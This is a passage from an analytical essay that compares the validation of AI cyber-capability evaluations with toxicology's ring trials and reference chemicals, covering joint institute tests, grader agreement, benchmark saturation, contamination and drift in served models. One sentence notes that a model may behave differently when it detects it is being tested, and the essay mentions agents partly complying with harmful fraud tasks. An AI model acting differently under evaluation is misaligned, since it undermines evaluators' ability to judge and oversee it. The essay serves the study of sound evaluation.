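The list of failures is less decisive than it looks. Jacobs and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so the list doesn't show how often ring trials find serious faults. Six of the eleven problems arose during transfer, before the blind stage. A developer might have found many of them by asking one or two other laboratories to try the test, at much lower cost than a full trial. Several authors work for companies, including Givaudan and BASF, that have already taken tests through ring trials, so they know the process well but have little reason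 to make it easier for competitors.

One of their suggestions, which may appeal to both sides, is that toxicologists could first decide whether a test measures something useful and then use a ring trial only to check its reproducibility. Toxicologists have already validated some tests for hormonal effects this way, without first showing that the results predict harm in animals. AI evaluators could likewise check whether two institutes get the same score on a set of hacking tasks long before anyone agrees on how the score relates to real attacks.

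### Three joint exercises

Government institutes from several countries formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their results side by side.

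On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured an accuracy of 89.9 percent, more than five points below the highest score. The three teams shared their code, read each other's logs, and found that their programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways and set different limits on how much text it could use to reason. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, compared with 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US. Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from how the test was run.

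The institutes' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension. The UK scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The teams had deliberately written different prompts rather than follow one protocol, and the US team had spent extra time on its prompts. The 9.4-point gap therefore shows how much the evaluator's choices can matter, but it isn't evidence of poor reproducibility.

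In toxicological terms, the work on GSM8K was a successful transfer stage, in which each team learned what its instructions had left out. The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence of reproducibility, because the teams compared results and corrected their code until they could explain the differences. To measure reproducibility, they would have had to freeze the code and test other models without seeing each other's results.

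A second exercise followed in February 2025. The third was the first to cover agents, and the network published its results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. The third exercise had two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

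For the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, anonymised as Model E and Model F. They used two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). They agreed on baseline settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings to see the effect.

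Changing the prompt or removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect on the success rate. In the analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but the summary of key findings swaps the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account on the institute's website, repeats the summary's version. The error is small, but a reader who used the summary to tune a test would adjust the wrong model.

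The most useful discovery came from a keyword search on Intercode, which found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. One task required the agent to download a file that anyone could open in an ordinary browser, but the test computer could not find the website, and both models failed all ten times. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten attempts.

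The faults probably lowered the scores somewhat. They may also have distorted the comparison between the models, since Model F encountered them more often or was worse at getting round them. But the faults may not have caused all the failures counted in the 13 and 40 percent figures. A keyword search can flag harmless error messages and miss real problems, and the affected tasks usually had another solution that a better model might have found.

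### What the institutes left out

The hacking strand came close to a ring trial in one respect, because three institutes began with the same settings. However, the main results don't show how closely the institutes' baseline results agreed. They give success rates by model, benchmark and setting, with no separate baseline for each institute.

The institutes could have measured this fairly precisely. Suppose two of them had each given a model ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, and it had succeeded about 60 percent of the time. Even with the most run-to-run variation possible at that success rate, a difference of about five percentage points between the institutes would have been statistically significant. Repeated attempts were important because about half the tasks had mixed results over the ten attempts, so two institutes that tried each task once would have disagreed on many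 of them by luck alone.

| Feature of a ring trial | Hacking strand of the third exercise |
|---|---|
| All laboratories use one fixed protocol | Only for the baseline |
| Enough items to estimate agreement | No: two models |
| Coded items | None reported: the published names are anonymous, but the institutes ran the models themselves |
| Separate results for each laboratory | Not in the main results |
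| Target for agreement, set in advance | None reported |
| Manager independent of the laboratories | No: the UK led the strand and also ran tests |

The number of models may be the most serious gap, since the institutes tested two models and the KeratinoSens laboratories tested 21 chemicals. The puzzles provide many data points, but they are part of the test, and a regulator wants to know whether two evaluators would reach the same conclusion about a model. If the institutes had agreed about both models, their true rate of agreement could still have been as low as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

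Seah and colleagues state that the purpose of the exercise was to learn about methods, so it would be unfair to call it a failed ring trial. The faults it uncovered justified the effort, but it doesn't provide evidence that government institutes would reach the same verdict on a dangerous model.

AI evaluators can also all repeat the same error, which toxicologists mostly avoid. Toxicology laboratories grow their own cells and buy their own plates, so a fault in one laboratory usually makes its results differ from the others'. AI institutes can share the entire test as software. For Cybench, all three used code from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If a task in a shared package names the wrong file, every evaluator gets the same wrong result, and their agreement makes the test look better than it is.

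A second evaluator could check the result in two ways. It could run the same code on its own computers, which would show whether the result depends on hardware, the model version or the way a company serves the model. It could also write new code from the written description of the test. This second check is closer to transfer in toxicology and more likely to reveal a wrong file name or a faulty rule for reading answers. But it takes more work, and a mistake by either evaluator could make the results differ.

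The network has not announced a fourth joint exercise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, where members presented written guidance and promised further work on agents. The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deliberately leaves out agentic evaluations, which include most of the serious tests of hacking. It does note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who follow it to show that their evaluations are reproducible.

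### Who or what is reliable?

If a second evaluator tests the same models on the same tasks with a different scaffold, the ranking may change even if neither evaluator made a mistake. Psychologists analyze such cases with *generalizability theory*, developed by Lee Cronbach, who also helped introduce construct validity, and his colleagues. They divide the variation in scores by source and determine which sources matter for a particular conclusion.

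*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI agents. The main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results on nine benchmarks. It contained almost 30,000 attempts at tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, although most possible combinations were missing. The benchmarks covered web browsing, programming, scientific work and customer service, but not hacking.

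For a single benchmark, their formula for the reliability of a ranking of models is:

reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/t + σ_MS²/s + σ_R²/(t × s))

The number of tasks is t and the number of scaffolds is s. The evaluator wants to measure the variance between models, σ_M², which is large if some models are much better than others whatever the task or scaffold. The variance σ_MT² is large if different models are good at different tasks, and σ_MS² is large if different models suit different scaffolds. The residual variance, σ_R², is all other variation, including luck. The result runs from 0, where the ranking gives no information about the models' general ability, to 1, where it is perfectly reliable.

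The formula leaves out how good a scaffold is on average, because a scaffold can change the models' order only if it helps some models more than others.

To see how it works, suppose that σ_M² is 1, σ_MT² is 1 and σ_MS² is 0.5. Hardy and colleagues measure these variances in log-odds because each attempt either succeeds or fails, and on that scale the residual variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is:

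1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/50) = 0.63

The scaffold accounts for most of the unreliability. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the denominator but does not change the 0.5.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability of model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 12 | 4 | 48 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

With these variances, 48 attempts spread over four scaffolds produce a more reliable ranking than any number of attempts in a single scaffold. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.097. The reliability of Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

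The same data can produce a very reliable ranking of finished products, each a model in a particular scaffold. A company choosing between products is paying partly for a good match between model and scaffold, so differences due to scaffolds count as real differences instead of error. In the example above, suppose also that scaffolds differ in average quality with a variance of 0.5 and in which tasks they suit with a variance of 1. Fifty tasks would then rank the products with a reliability of 0.95.

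Across the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. An evaluator can therefore be confident that one pair beats another on a benchmark and still have little idea which of the two models is better.

This matters for cyber evaluations because people use them to judge both finished products and what an attacker could do with a model. For the second purpose, even a ranking that holds across a range of ordinary scaffolds isn't enough, because an attacker needs only one scaffold that works well.

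The estimates for the models are fairly rough because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate precisely how scaffolds in general affect the ranking. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well one scaffold's ranking of models would match another's. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. For CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, it was 0.852, with a range from 0.631 to 0.947. The difference between the benchmarks seems real, but the numbers could easily change with more data.

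For ranking models on agentic work in general, Hardy and colleagues recommend using a few tasks from each of many benchmarks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the estimated reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This advice doesn't apply directly to hacking evaluations, which are meant to measure one capability, so performance in customer service is irrelevant. Using several independently written sets of hacking tasks might raise reliability in a similar way, but nobody has tested this.

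Hardy and colleagues did not treat the evaluator as a separate source of variation, though the formula could include one. If institutes' tests favour different models, perhaps because each institute has tuned its prompts on a different one, that adds a term to the denominator. With a hypothetical variance of 0.25 for that term, reliability for 50 tasks, four scaffolds and one institute would fall from 0.86 to 0.71. Estimating the actual variance would take a ring trial, in which several institutes test the same set of models.

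If an institute is equally strict with every model, its strictness does not affect their ranking. It still affects whether a model reaches a capability threshold, because that depends on the model's score, not its rank. Hardy and colleagues found that, on every benchmark, scores were substantially less reliable than rankings. So two institutes could agree on which of ten models is best at hacking but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

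### When graders disagree

Two evaluators can also give the same agent different marks for the same actions. In the fraud and leaks strand of the third joint exercise, two AI models graded records of what agents had done, and people graded the same records. On average across nine languages, one model disagreed with the people in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent.

The AI graders were usually more lenient than people. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but AI graders sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. In another case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. These figures concern whether agents behaved safely, so they don't apply to the hacking puzzles, where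 a program can check whether the agent found the flag.

A disagreement rate of 23 percent means that the grader and the people agreed 77 percent of the time, which sounds better than it is. Two graders who pass and fail agents at random will sometimes agree by luck. Statisticians therefore use chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. In the joint exercise, agents passed roughly 35 percent of the time. If the people and the AI grader each passed agents at that rate, they would agree by chance in 0.35² + 0.65², or about 54.5 percent, of cases. Agreement of 77 percent then gives a kappa of about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

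Correcting for chance agreement matters even more on hard tasks. If an agent fails 95 percent of its attempts, a grader that marked every attempt as a failure would agree with a careful human 95 percent of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

Researchers often leave this check out. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and related topics and found that 26 (47 percent) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. That percentage can't be generalized to all such papers, because Caban picked the 55 by hand to cover different kinds of success and failure. Five of them, including a survey and two theoretical papers, also involved no grading.

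Caban classified all 55 papers and had three AI models from different companies do the same. The four coders agreed well on which measure a paper used, scoring 0.834 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less, at 0.536, on whether the measure was suitable. This makes Caban's broader claim that about 80 percent of the papers used a wrong, incomplete or missing measure less secure. The four coders' figures ranged from 61 to 84 percent. The AI coders also had to quote the sentence that supported each answer, and 8 to 10 percent of their quotations did not appear in the papers.

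Many of the 26 papers describe benchmarks graded by a fixed program. Such a program always gives the same mark to the same work, so there is no point in measuring its consistency, but its marks can still be wrong. Caban cites a comparison by Gurram in which a program that searched for the expected words agreed with human graders barely more often than chance (kappa of 0.049). Kappa was 0.567 for a single AI grader and 0.835 between two people. Caban also cites a study of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of airline booking tasks.

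NAAIMES recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. For capture-the-flag puzzles, the sample should include successes as well as failures, since an agent may have found the flag by a shortcut. Two evaluators may disagree about whether a shortcut counts as a success.

Two institutes could find out how much this contributes to their disagreements by exchanging records and grading each other's without seeing the original marks. If they gave the same records different marks, their grading would be at fault. If their marks agreed but they had still reported different scores for the model, the difference would come from how they ran the model or from chance.

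## Why are monthly model releases harder to handle than a stream of new chemicals?

Toxicologists build their tests for chemicals that nobody has tested yet, so novelty alone can't be the reason. *Setting off on the right path* (Pohl, Morel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for scientists who develop test methods, gives two to five years as the average time needed to develop an OECD test guideline. Companies keep inventing chemicals in the meantime, but laboratories can still run KeratinoSens, which the OECD adopted in 2015, on a chemical first made this year, once they check that it falls within the test's applicability domain.

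A new item can still fall within the range a test was validated for, and most new chemicals do. A leading AI model often falls outside that range, and it can also change in ways that a chemical can't.

### How toxicologists decide whether a chemical is in range

Some exclusions follow from how a test works. The OECD's *In Chemico Skin Sensitisation* (2023), the guideline that covers the DPRA, excludes metal compounds from the test. The DPRA relies on chemicals forming covalent bonds with its protein fragments, and metals react with proteins in other ways. Nickel is a common cause of skin allergy, but a low reading for a nickel salt would not be evidence that the salt is safe.

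Other limits make only negative results less reliable. The DPRA contains no enzymes, so it can't detect a sensitiser that becomes reactive only after enzymes in the skin have altered it. When a chemical dissolves poorly, the OECD accepts a positive result at a lower concentration but draws no firm conclusion from a negative one, as with KeratinoSens.

Toxicologists also compare a new chemical with the ones used in validation. The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) describes 168 reference chemicals, with molecular weights from 30 to 513 grams per mole. Their log P, a measure of how much better a chemical dissolves in a fatty solvent than in water, runs from −3.9 to 9.4. A chemical within these limits can still be unusual in how it reacts. The set includes 29 chemicals that may bind to proteins through a reaction called Michael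 addition, but only three that may do so through another, called SNAr.

One of the OECD's approved combinations of tests includes the QSAR Toolbox, a computer program that predicts skin sensitisation from a chemical's structure. The OECD's *Guideline on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2023) sets out how to determine whether a chemical is within the program's range. The limits of that range are based on the substances the program predicted correctly, out of 2,268 with animal data.

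| Layer | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Physical properties | Do the molecular weight, fat solubility, water solubility and vapour pressure lie within the known limits? |
| Structure | Does every small fragment of the molecule also occur in a correctly predicted substance? |
| Mechanism | Does the molecule's predicted ability to bind to skin proteins fit the verdict? |

A positive prediction has to pass only the check on mechanism, because the molecule contains a group of atoms known from other sensitisers, but a negative prediction based only on the absence of such groups has to pass all three checks. The OECD's reasons are that a chemical without a known warning group may still be harmful, and that a missed sensitiser could hurt people.

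If the program's prediction is out of range, toxicologists check whether it could have changed the answer. The DPRA and the h-CLAT can add up to three points each, the program can add one, and a chemical with two or more points counts as a sensitiser. Without a usable prediction, a chemical that scores zero on the two laboratory tests still counts as a non-sensitiser, because one more point would not change the result. If it scores one, the result is inconclusive and toxicologists need other evidence.

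A new kind of test can extend the range of chemicals that toxicologists can assess. Epi2SensA uses laboratory-grown skin that has its own enzymes, and technicians can put greasy chemicals directly on its surface. Pellevoisin and colleagues report that the test correctly classified five of six sensitisers that air or enzymes must first activate. Six is a small sample, but toxicologists could at least find chemicals of this difficult kind and test them.

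All these checks rely on facts that a laboratory can establish without running the test. The equivalent facts about an AI model might include its size, training data and training compute, but Zhu notes that developers mostly don't publish the sizes of leading models. The most important property is probably the model's capability, which the evaluation is meant to measure. An evaluator may therefore be unable to tell whether a model is in range until after the test, and perhaps not even then.

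### Beyond the strongest model checked

The OECD's definition of reference chemicals, which van der Zalm and colleagues reproduce, requires them to cover the full range of expected responses, from strong to weak to negative. Toxicologists can meet this requirement because strong sensitisers already exist. If new chemicals arrived in no particular order of strength, the next one would have a 1 in 169 chance of being stronger than all 168 reference chemicals.

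Developers usually release a new flagship AI model because it outperforms the last one, so models don't arrive in random order. In Zhu's leaderboard data, release date had a correlation of about 0.7 with the main factor behind the scores. Many new models are small or cheap and score well within the range of earlier models, but the ones that worry regulators are usually among the highest-scoring.

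Testing a chemical or model beyond the reference range isn't always a problem. A chemical stronger than any reference sensitiser should still test positive, and an evaluation that correctly flagged several dangerous models should also flag a more capable one. The difficulty is greatest before any model has crossed the threshold. Suppose evaluators have checked a cyber evaluation on ten models, none of which could carry out a serious attack. They may know how often it raises a false alarm, but they can't begin to measure how often it misses dangerous models until they have one to test.

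When the reviewers of KeratinoSens had too few non-sensitisers, they could ask Givaudan for data on more of them, but AI evaluators can't get models more capable than any that exist.

Monthly model releases mainly threaten relevance. A more capable model may get its score in a new way, for example by exploiting a fault in the test environment that weaker models never found. As with metals, the usual link between the test result and the property it is meant to measure would then no longer hold. Reliability is also at risk if evaluators assume that a new model's results will vary between runs as much as an older model's did.

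### Running out of room at the top

An evaluation can also become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied this in 60 text-based benchmarks for language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They drew candidates from 61 reports by major AI developers and from highly cited papers, then added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. They recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its number of questions and whether the test questions were public.

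They call a benchmark saturated if its top models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. To measure this, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index S is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 if the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

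Saturation affected 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The figure for young benchmarks matters more here, because if AI evaluators took two to five years to validate a test, as the OECD does with a guideline, many tests would no longer distinguish between the best models by the time the work was finished.

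The exact counts depend heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, which they made so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. For example, if a benchmark has 400 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 92 and 89 percent, using √400, or 20, effective questions gives an S of 0.90, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 400 gives an S of 0.12, which counts as low.

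When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The benchmarks' ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The formula also helps explain why benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, since extra questions shrink SE and so lower S.

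The index measures only how close the top scores are, so five models that all scored about 20 percent could produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call it stagnation when the models are not near the ceiling. They also found no advantage for benchmarks with private test questions, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to rule out a useful effect. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to hold up better than others of similar age.

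Whether saturation matters depends on where the threshold is. The DPRA has a ceiling too, since a chemical can't use up more than 100 percent of the protein fragments. But the threshold for a positive result is an average of only 6.38 percent, so a chemical that uses up half the fragments and one that uses up nearly all of them are both clearly positive. The ceiling would matter more to someone ranking strong sensitisers. The OECD has a separate version of the test that measures the speed of the reaction and can identify the strongest class.

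A set of hacking puzzles that every leading model solves may still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not whether it has reached a higher one. The puzzles have lost relevance, and agreement between runs won't reveal this, because a model that solves every puzzle gets the same result each time.

### Tests that end up in the training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and this text may include an evaluation's tasks or solutions. AI researchers call this contamination, and it means a model's score can come partly from memory instead of skill.

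For example, suppose that a model can solve 40 percent of hacking puzzles it has never seen. It has seen solutions to 30 of the 100 puzzles in a test, and it solves 90 percent of those. Its expected score is:

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55%

The model scores 15 percentage points higher on this test than on new puzzles. Repeating the test, even at another institute, would give about the same result. Contamination therefore threatens the test's relevance but not its reliability. It can also exaggerate progress, because any given test is more likely to have appeared in a later model's training data.

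Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's warning that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant software projects in training. Many of the tasks that models often fail also have faulty checks that reject correct solutions. This contamination can therefore raise some scores while faulty grading lowers others, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes.

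Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. These faults included wrong answers, ambiguous questions and unstable set-ups as well as contamination, so the total doesn't show how many of the tests had leaked. The faulty benchmarks were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others, which gave researchers more time to find the faults.

Developers can fit a toxicology test to the chemicals, as Givaudan partly did with KeratinoSens, but chemicals can't adapt to the test. The OECD can therefore publish ten substances that every new laboratory must try before it uses the DPRA, and those substances will be just as useful next year. If an AI evaluator publishes ten hacking puzzles with solutions, the puzzles may no longer be a valid test for any model trained afterwards, because its training data could include the solutions.

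Keeping a test secret reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a developer who knows the test's general format can train a model on similar tasks. The score may then rise faster than the broader ability it is supposed to measure. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that older benchmarks are more saturated partly because developers have repeatedly worked towards the same fixed target, although their study can't establish the cause.

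### The same name for a different model

Many evaluators use a model through an online service and never hold a copy of it. The company that runs the service can replace the trained network, change the hidden instructions sent with each request, or adjust the default settings, all without changing the name users see. If it doesn't announce the change, an evaluator may think two results concern the same model when they don't.

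Changing a single setting can have a large effect. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, setting the temperature to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's coding score by about a third. If a company made such a change to a live service, an evaluator who ran the test ten times before and ten times after could find that the scores agreed well within each set of runs but differed widely between the two sets.

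Jo and Wilson offer a formula that helps to explain why more runs wouldn't solve this. In simplified form, a model's score on a task is:

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability on the task, and ε is random error. The other terms are the effects of the task's wording (x), the settings (h) and the surrounding context (c), such as hidden instructions. Averaging repeated runs removes the random error but not r(h), because r(h) is the same in every run under the same settings.

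Unannounced changes to a model threaten reliability, because a repeat of the test may give a different result for no visible reason. They also threaten relevance, since an accurate result from March may not apply to the model people are using in June. An evaluator can avoid much of this with an open model by keeping the downloaded file. With a closed model, outsiders can repeat the evaluation only as long as the company keeps the old version available.

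Chemicals also sometimes change while keeping the same name. Limonene, a fragrance ingredient, can become a sensitiser after it reacts with air, so an old bottle and a fresh one may give different results. *Haptenation*, a review of how sensitisers bind to proteins, estimates that about a third of known skin sensitisers must first be activated by enzymes or by a process such as oxidation. But a laboratory can store a sample away from air, check its purity and analyse it again later, while an outside evaluator has no comparable way to examine a closed model.

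The materials used in a toxicity test can also drift. Cell lines may change as laboratories grow them over many generations, and new batches of ingredients may differ from old ones. The OECD warns that some supplies of acetonitrile, a solvent, can make the DPRA's protein fragments unstable, so laboratories have to check each new batch. As a control, every run also includes cinnamic aldehyde, which has to use up between 60.8 and 100 percent of one fragment and between 40.2 and 69 percent of the other. If it doesn't, the laboratory repeats the run. This check works because cinnamic aldehyde stays the same, whereas a closed AI model used as a control could change.

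### Different models need different scaffolds

A scaffold that helps one model score as high as it can may lower another model's score. Suppose evaluators chose a scaffold because it suited last year's models, and they require extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 percent or more. A new model scores 50 percent with that scaffold and 65 percent with another. If the protocol allows only the first scaffold, every institute that follows it may agree that the model is below the threshold, even though an attacker could use the second scaffold to get performance above it.

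Relevance and reliability conflict here. Using a fixed scaffold makes results easier to reproduce but may make them less relevant to what an attacker could achieve. Choosing a scaffold separately for each model may make the results more relevant, but they then depend on the evaluator's skill and effort in choosing it.

Laboratories that run the DPRA make a similar choice when they pick a solvent for each chemical. The OECD guideline lists several, including water, acetone and acetonitrile, and allows others if a control shows that they leave the protein fragments stable. A technician can see that a solvent has worked when the chemical dissolves completely and the liquid is clear. An evaluator has no comparable way to check that a scaffold has brought out everything a model can do, so a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill or that nobody has yet found the right scaffold for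 it.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem with no counterpart in toxicology. This mainly threatens the test's relevance, but it can also harm reliability if the model detects only some versions of the test.

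## What can replace reference chemicals?

AI evaluators can find at least partial substitutes for most uses of reference chemicals. They can use stored AI models to show that an institute is competent and that a particular run worked, and they can use results that two tests have in common to put both tests on one scale. Estimating how often a test is right is much harder, because it would take a large set of models whose dangerous abilities are already well established, and no such set exists.

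### Four jobs for known substances

In a validation study, toxicologists estimate a test's accuracy by comparing its results on reference chemicals with the accepted answers. For skin sensitisation, most of those answers come from the mouse test and include its mistakes.

A laboratory that adopts a validated test has to show that its staff can run it. The staff test *proficiency chemicals*, usually a subset of the reference chemicals, and check that they get the expected results. Eurofins, a testing company, reports that its Munich laboratory used KeratinoSens to test six sensitisers and four non-sensitisers and classified all ten correctly.

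Controls show whether a particular run worked. Another testing company, Cyprotex (2021), includes two controls in its KeratinoSens runs. Cinnamic aldehyde should make the cells produce more light, and sodium dodecyl sulfate, a detergent, should not. If either gives the wrong result, the laboratory can't trust the other readings from that run.

Finally, developers can use known substances to show that a new test is equivalent to a similar one that regulators already accept. Toxicologists call the new test a "me-too" method. OECD's *Validation Report of the αlpha-Sens® Test Method Validation Study* (2026) covers a me-too version of KeratinoSens that does not use serum from unborn calves. A me-too test has to meet OECD targets for reproducibility and predictive capacity on a prescribed set of reference chemicals. This shortcut is reasonable because the new test relies on the same biological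 mechanism as the old one.

### The trouble with easy cases

*Regarding the References for Reference Chemicals of Alternative Methods* (2019) lists the properties of good proficiency chemicals. Together, they cover different physical states and several chemical classes, and produce the full range of responses. Each is sold at a reasonable price and has high-quality reference data. The paper describes cases in which poorly supported choices of chemicals made it hard for laboratories to reproduce the reference results. If the accepted answer for a chemical is wrong, a competent laboratory may look incompetent. The set also needs enough negatives, which the KeratinoSens study at first lacked.

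These aims can conflict. *Exploring Multi-Objective Trade-offs in Reference Compound Selection* (Ohto, Yoshikai and colleagues, 2025) scored lists of chemicals on how much their members differed in structure, physical properties and toxicity. It compared lists that experts had chosen for Japanese validation studies with random lists and lists from a search algorithm. The three groups balanced the aims differently, and the choice of list affected how well a computer model appeared to predict toxicity. The study did not repeat any laboratory tests, and it ignored cost and availability, which limit real choices. Still, two validation studies of the same test could report different accuracies only because their organisers preferred different kinds of variety.

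Chemicals with the best data are often the easiest to classify. A strong sensitiser tends to give the same result in every animal study, so a rule that accepts only chemicals with consistent data will favour strong ones. KeratinoSens missed 11 of 27 weak sensitisers but none of the extreme ones. At those rates, it would detect about 92 percent of a set with eight extreme and two weak sensitisers, but about 67 percent of a set with two extreme and eight weak ones.

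AI evaluators would make the same mistake if they checked a cyber evaluation by confirming that it separates this year's best models from those of 2022, because almost any test would do that. Models close to the capability threshold are the informative cases, but their correct classification is also the most open to dispute.

### Candidates to replace them

Four substitutes seem plausible. No source appears to judge them against all four jobs, so the ratings here are proposals.

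| Substitute | Estimating accuracy | Showing competence | Checking a run | Showing equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored open-weight models | Weak | Good | Good | Good, up to the models' own level |
| Models trained to have or lack a skill | Fair, for narrow skills | Good | Good | Fair |
| Tasks of known difficulty for people | Weak | Fair | Good for finding broken tasks | Fair |
| Common tasks that link two tests | None | Weak | Weak | Good |

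### Keeping old models

Open-weight models are the closest thing in AI to a reference chemical such as cinnamic aldehyde, because anyone can download one and run the same file next year.

Evaluators could set a range of acceptable scores for each stored model, as the OECD does for cinnamic aldehyde in the DPRA. Suppose a stored model averages 40 percent on a set of hacking puzzles over repeated runs at several institutes, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An institute that gets 25 percent should look for a fault before it tests anything new.

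The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does something similar. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. It reproduced the developer's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test to rule out errors in the set-up. Such errors can be large enough to matter, since the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on other mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. But these tests would not reveal a broken hacking environment, so a cyber evaluation needs a control that involves hacking.

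The evaluator must store the model's name and details such as its version and scaffold. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to offer users that version. Someone who later ran the full version, or used another scaffold, might get a different score and wrongly conclude that the test had drifted.

Stored models can also help detect leaked tasks, since a model can't have memorised puzzles written after its training ended. Suppose an evaluator replaces an old set of puzzles with a new one, and several stored models that predate both sets score 40 percent on each. The two sets are about equally hard for those models. If a new model scores 70 percent on the old set and 55 percent on the new one, its training data probably included some of the old solutions.

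*FrontierCS 2* uses a stored open-weight model, Kimi K2.7, as the zero point of its scale. It ran the model only for this purpose and left it out of the results. A fixed zero makes later scores easier to compare, but it doesn't show which scores are dangerous.

The main weakness of open-weight models as references is that they lag behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and another open model level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. A stored model that fails all the hardest tasks can't show whether those tasks work, because it would score zero either way. Developers could provide stronger references by keeping frozen copies of their closed models and letting evaluators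 use them, though outsiders would have to trust that the copies had not changed.

To estimate accuracy, evaluators also need evidence from outside the test that establishes the right verdict for each stored model. GLM-5.3 may be the best candidate so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A cyber evaluation that found GLM-5.3 unable to write serious exploits would therefore be wrong. This is one positive case for one part of cyber-attack capability, and evaluators would need dozens of cases.

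### Models with a known skill

Two versions of the same model that differ in one skill would make a good pair of references, one positive and one negative. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are close to such a pair. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that both use the same base model and that every gain came from further training. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. An evaluation of exploit writing that can't distinguish the two models is probably not sensitive enough.

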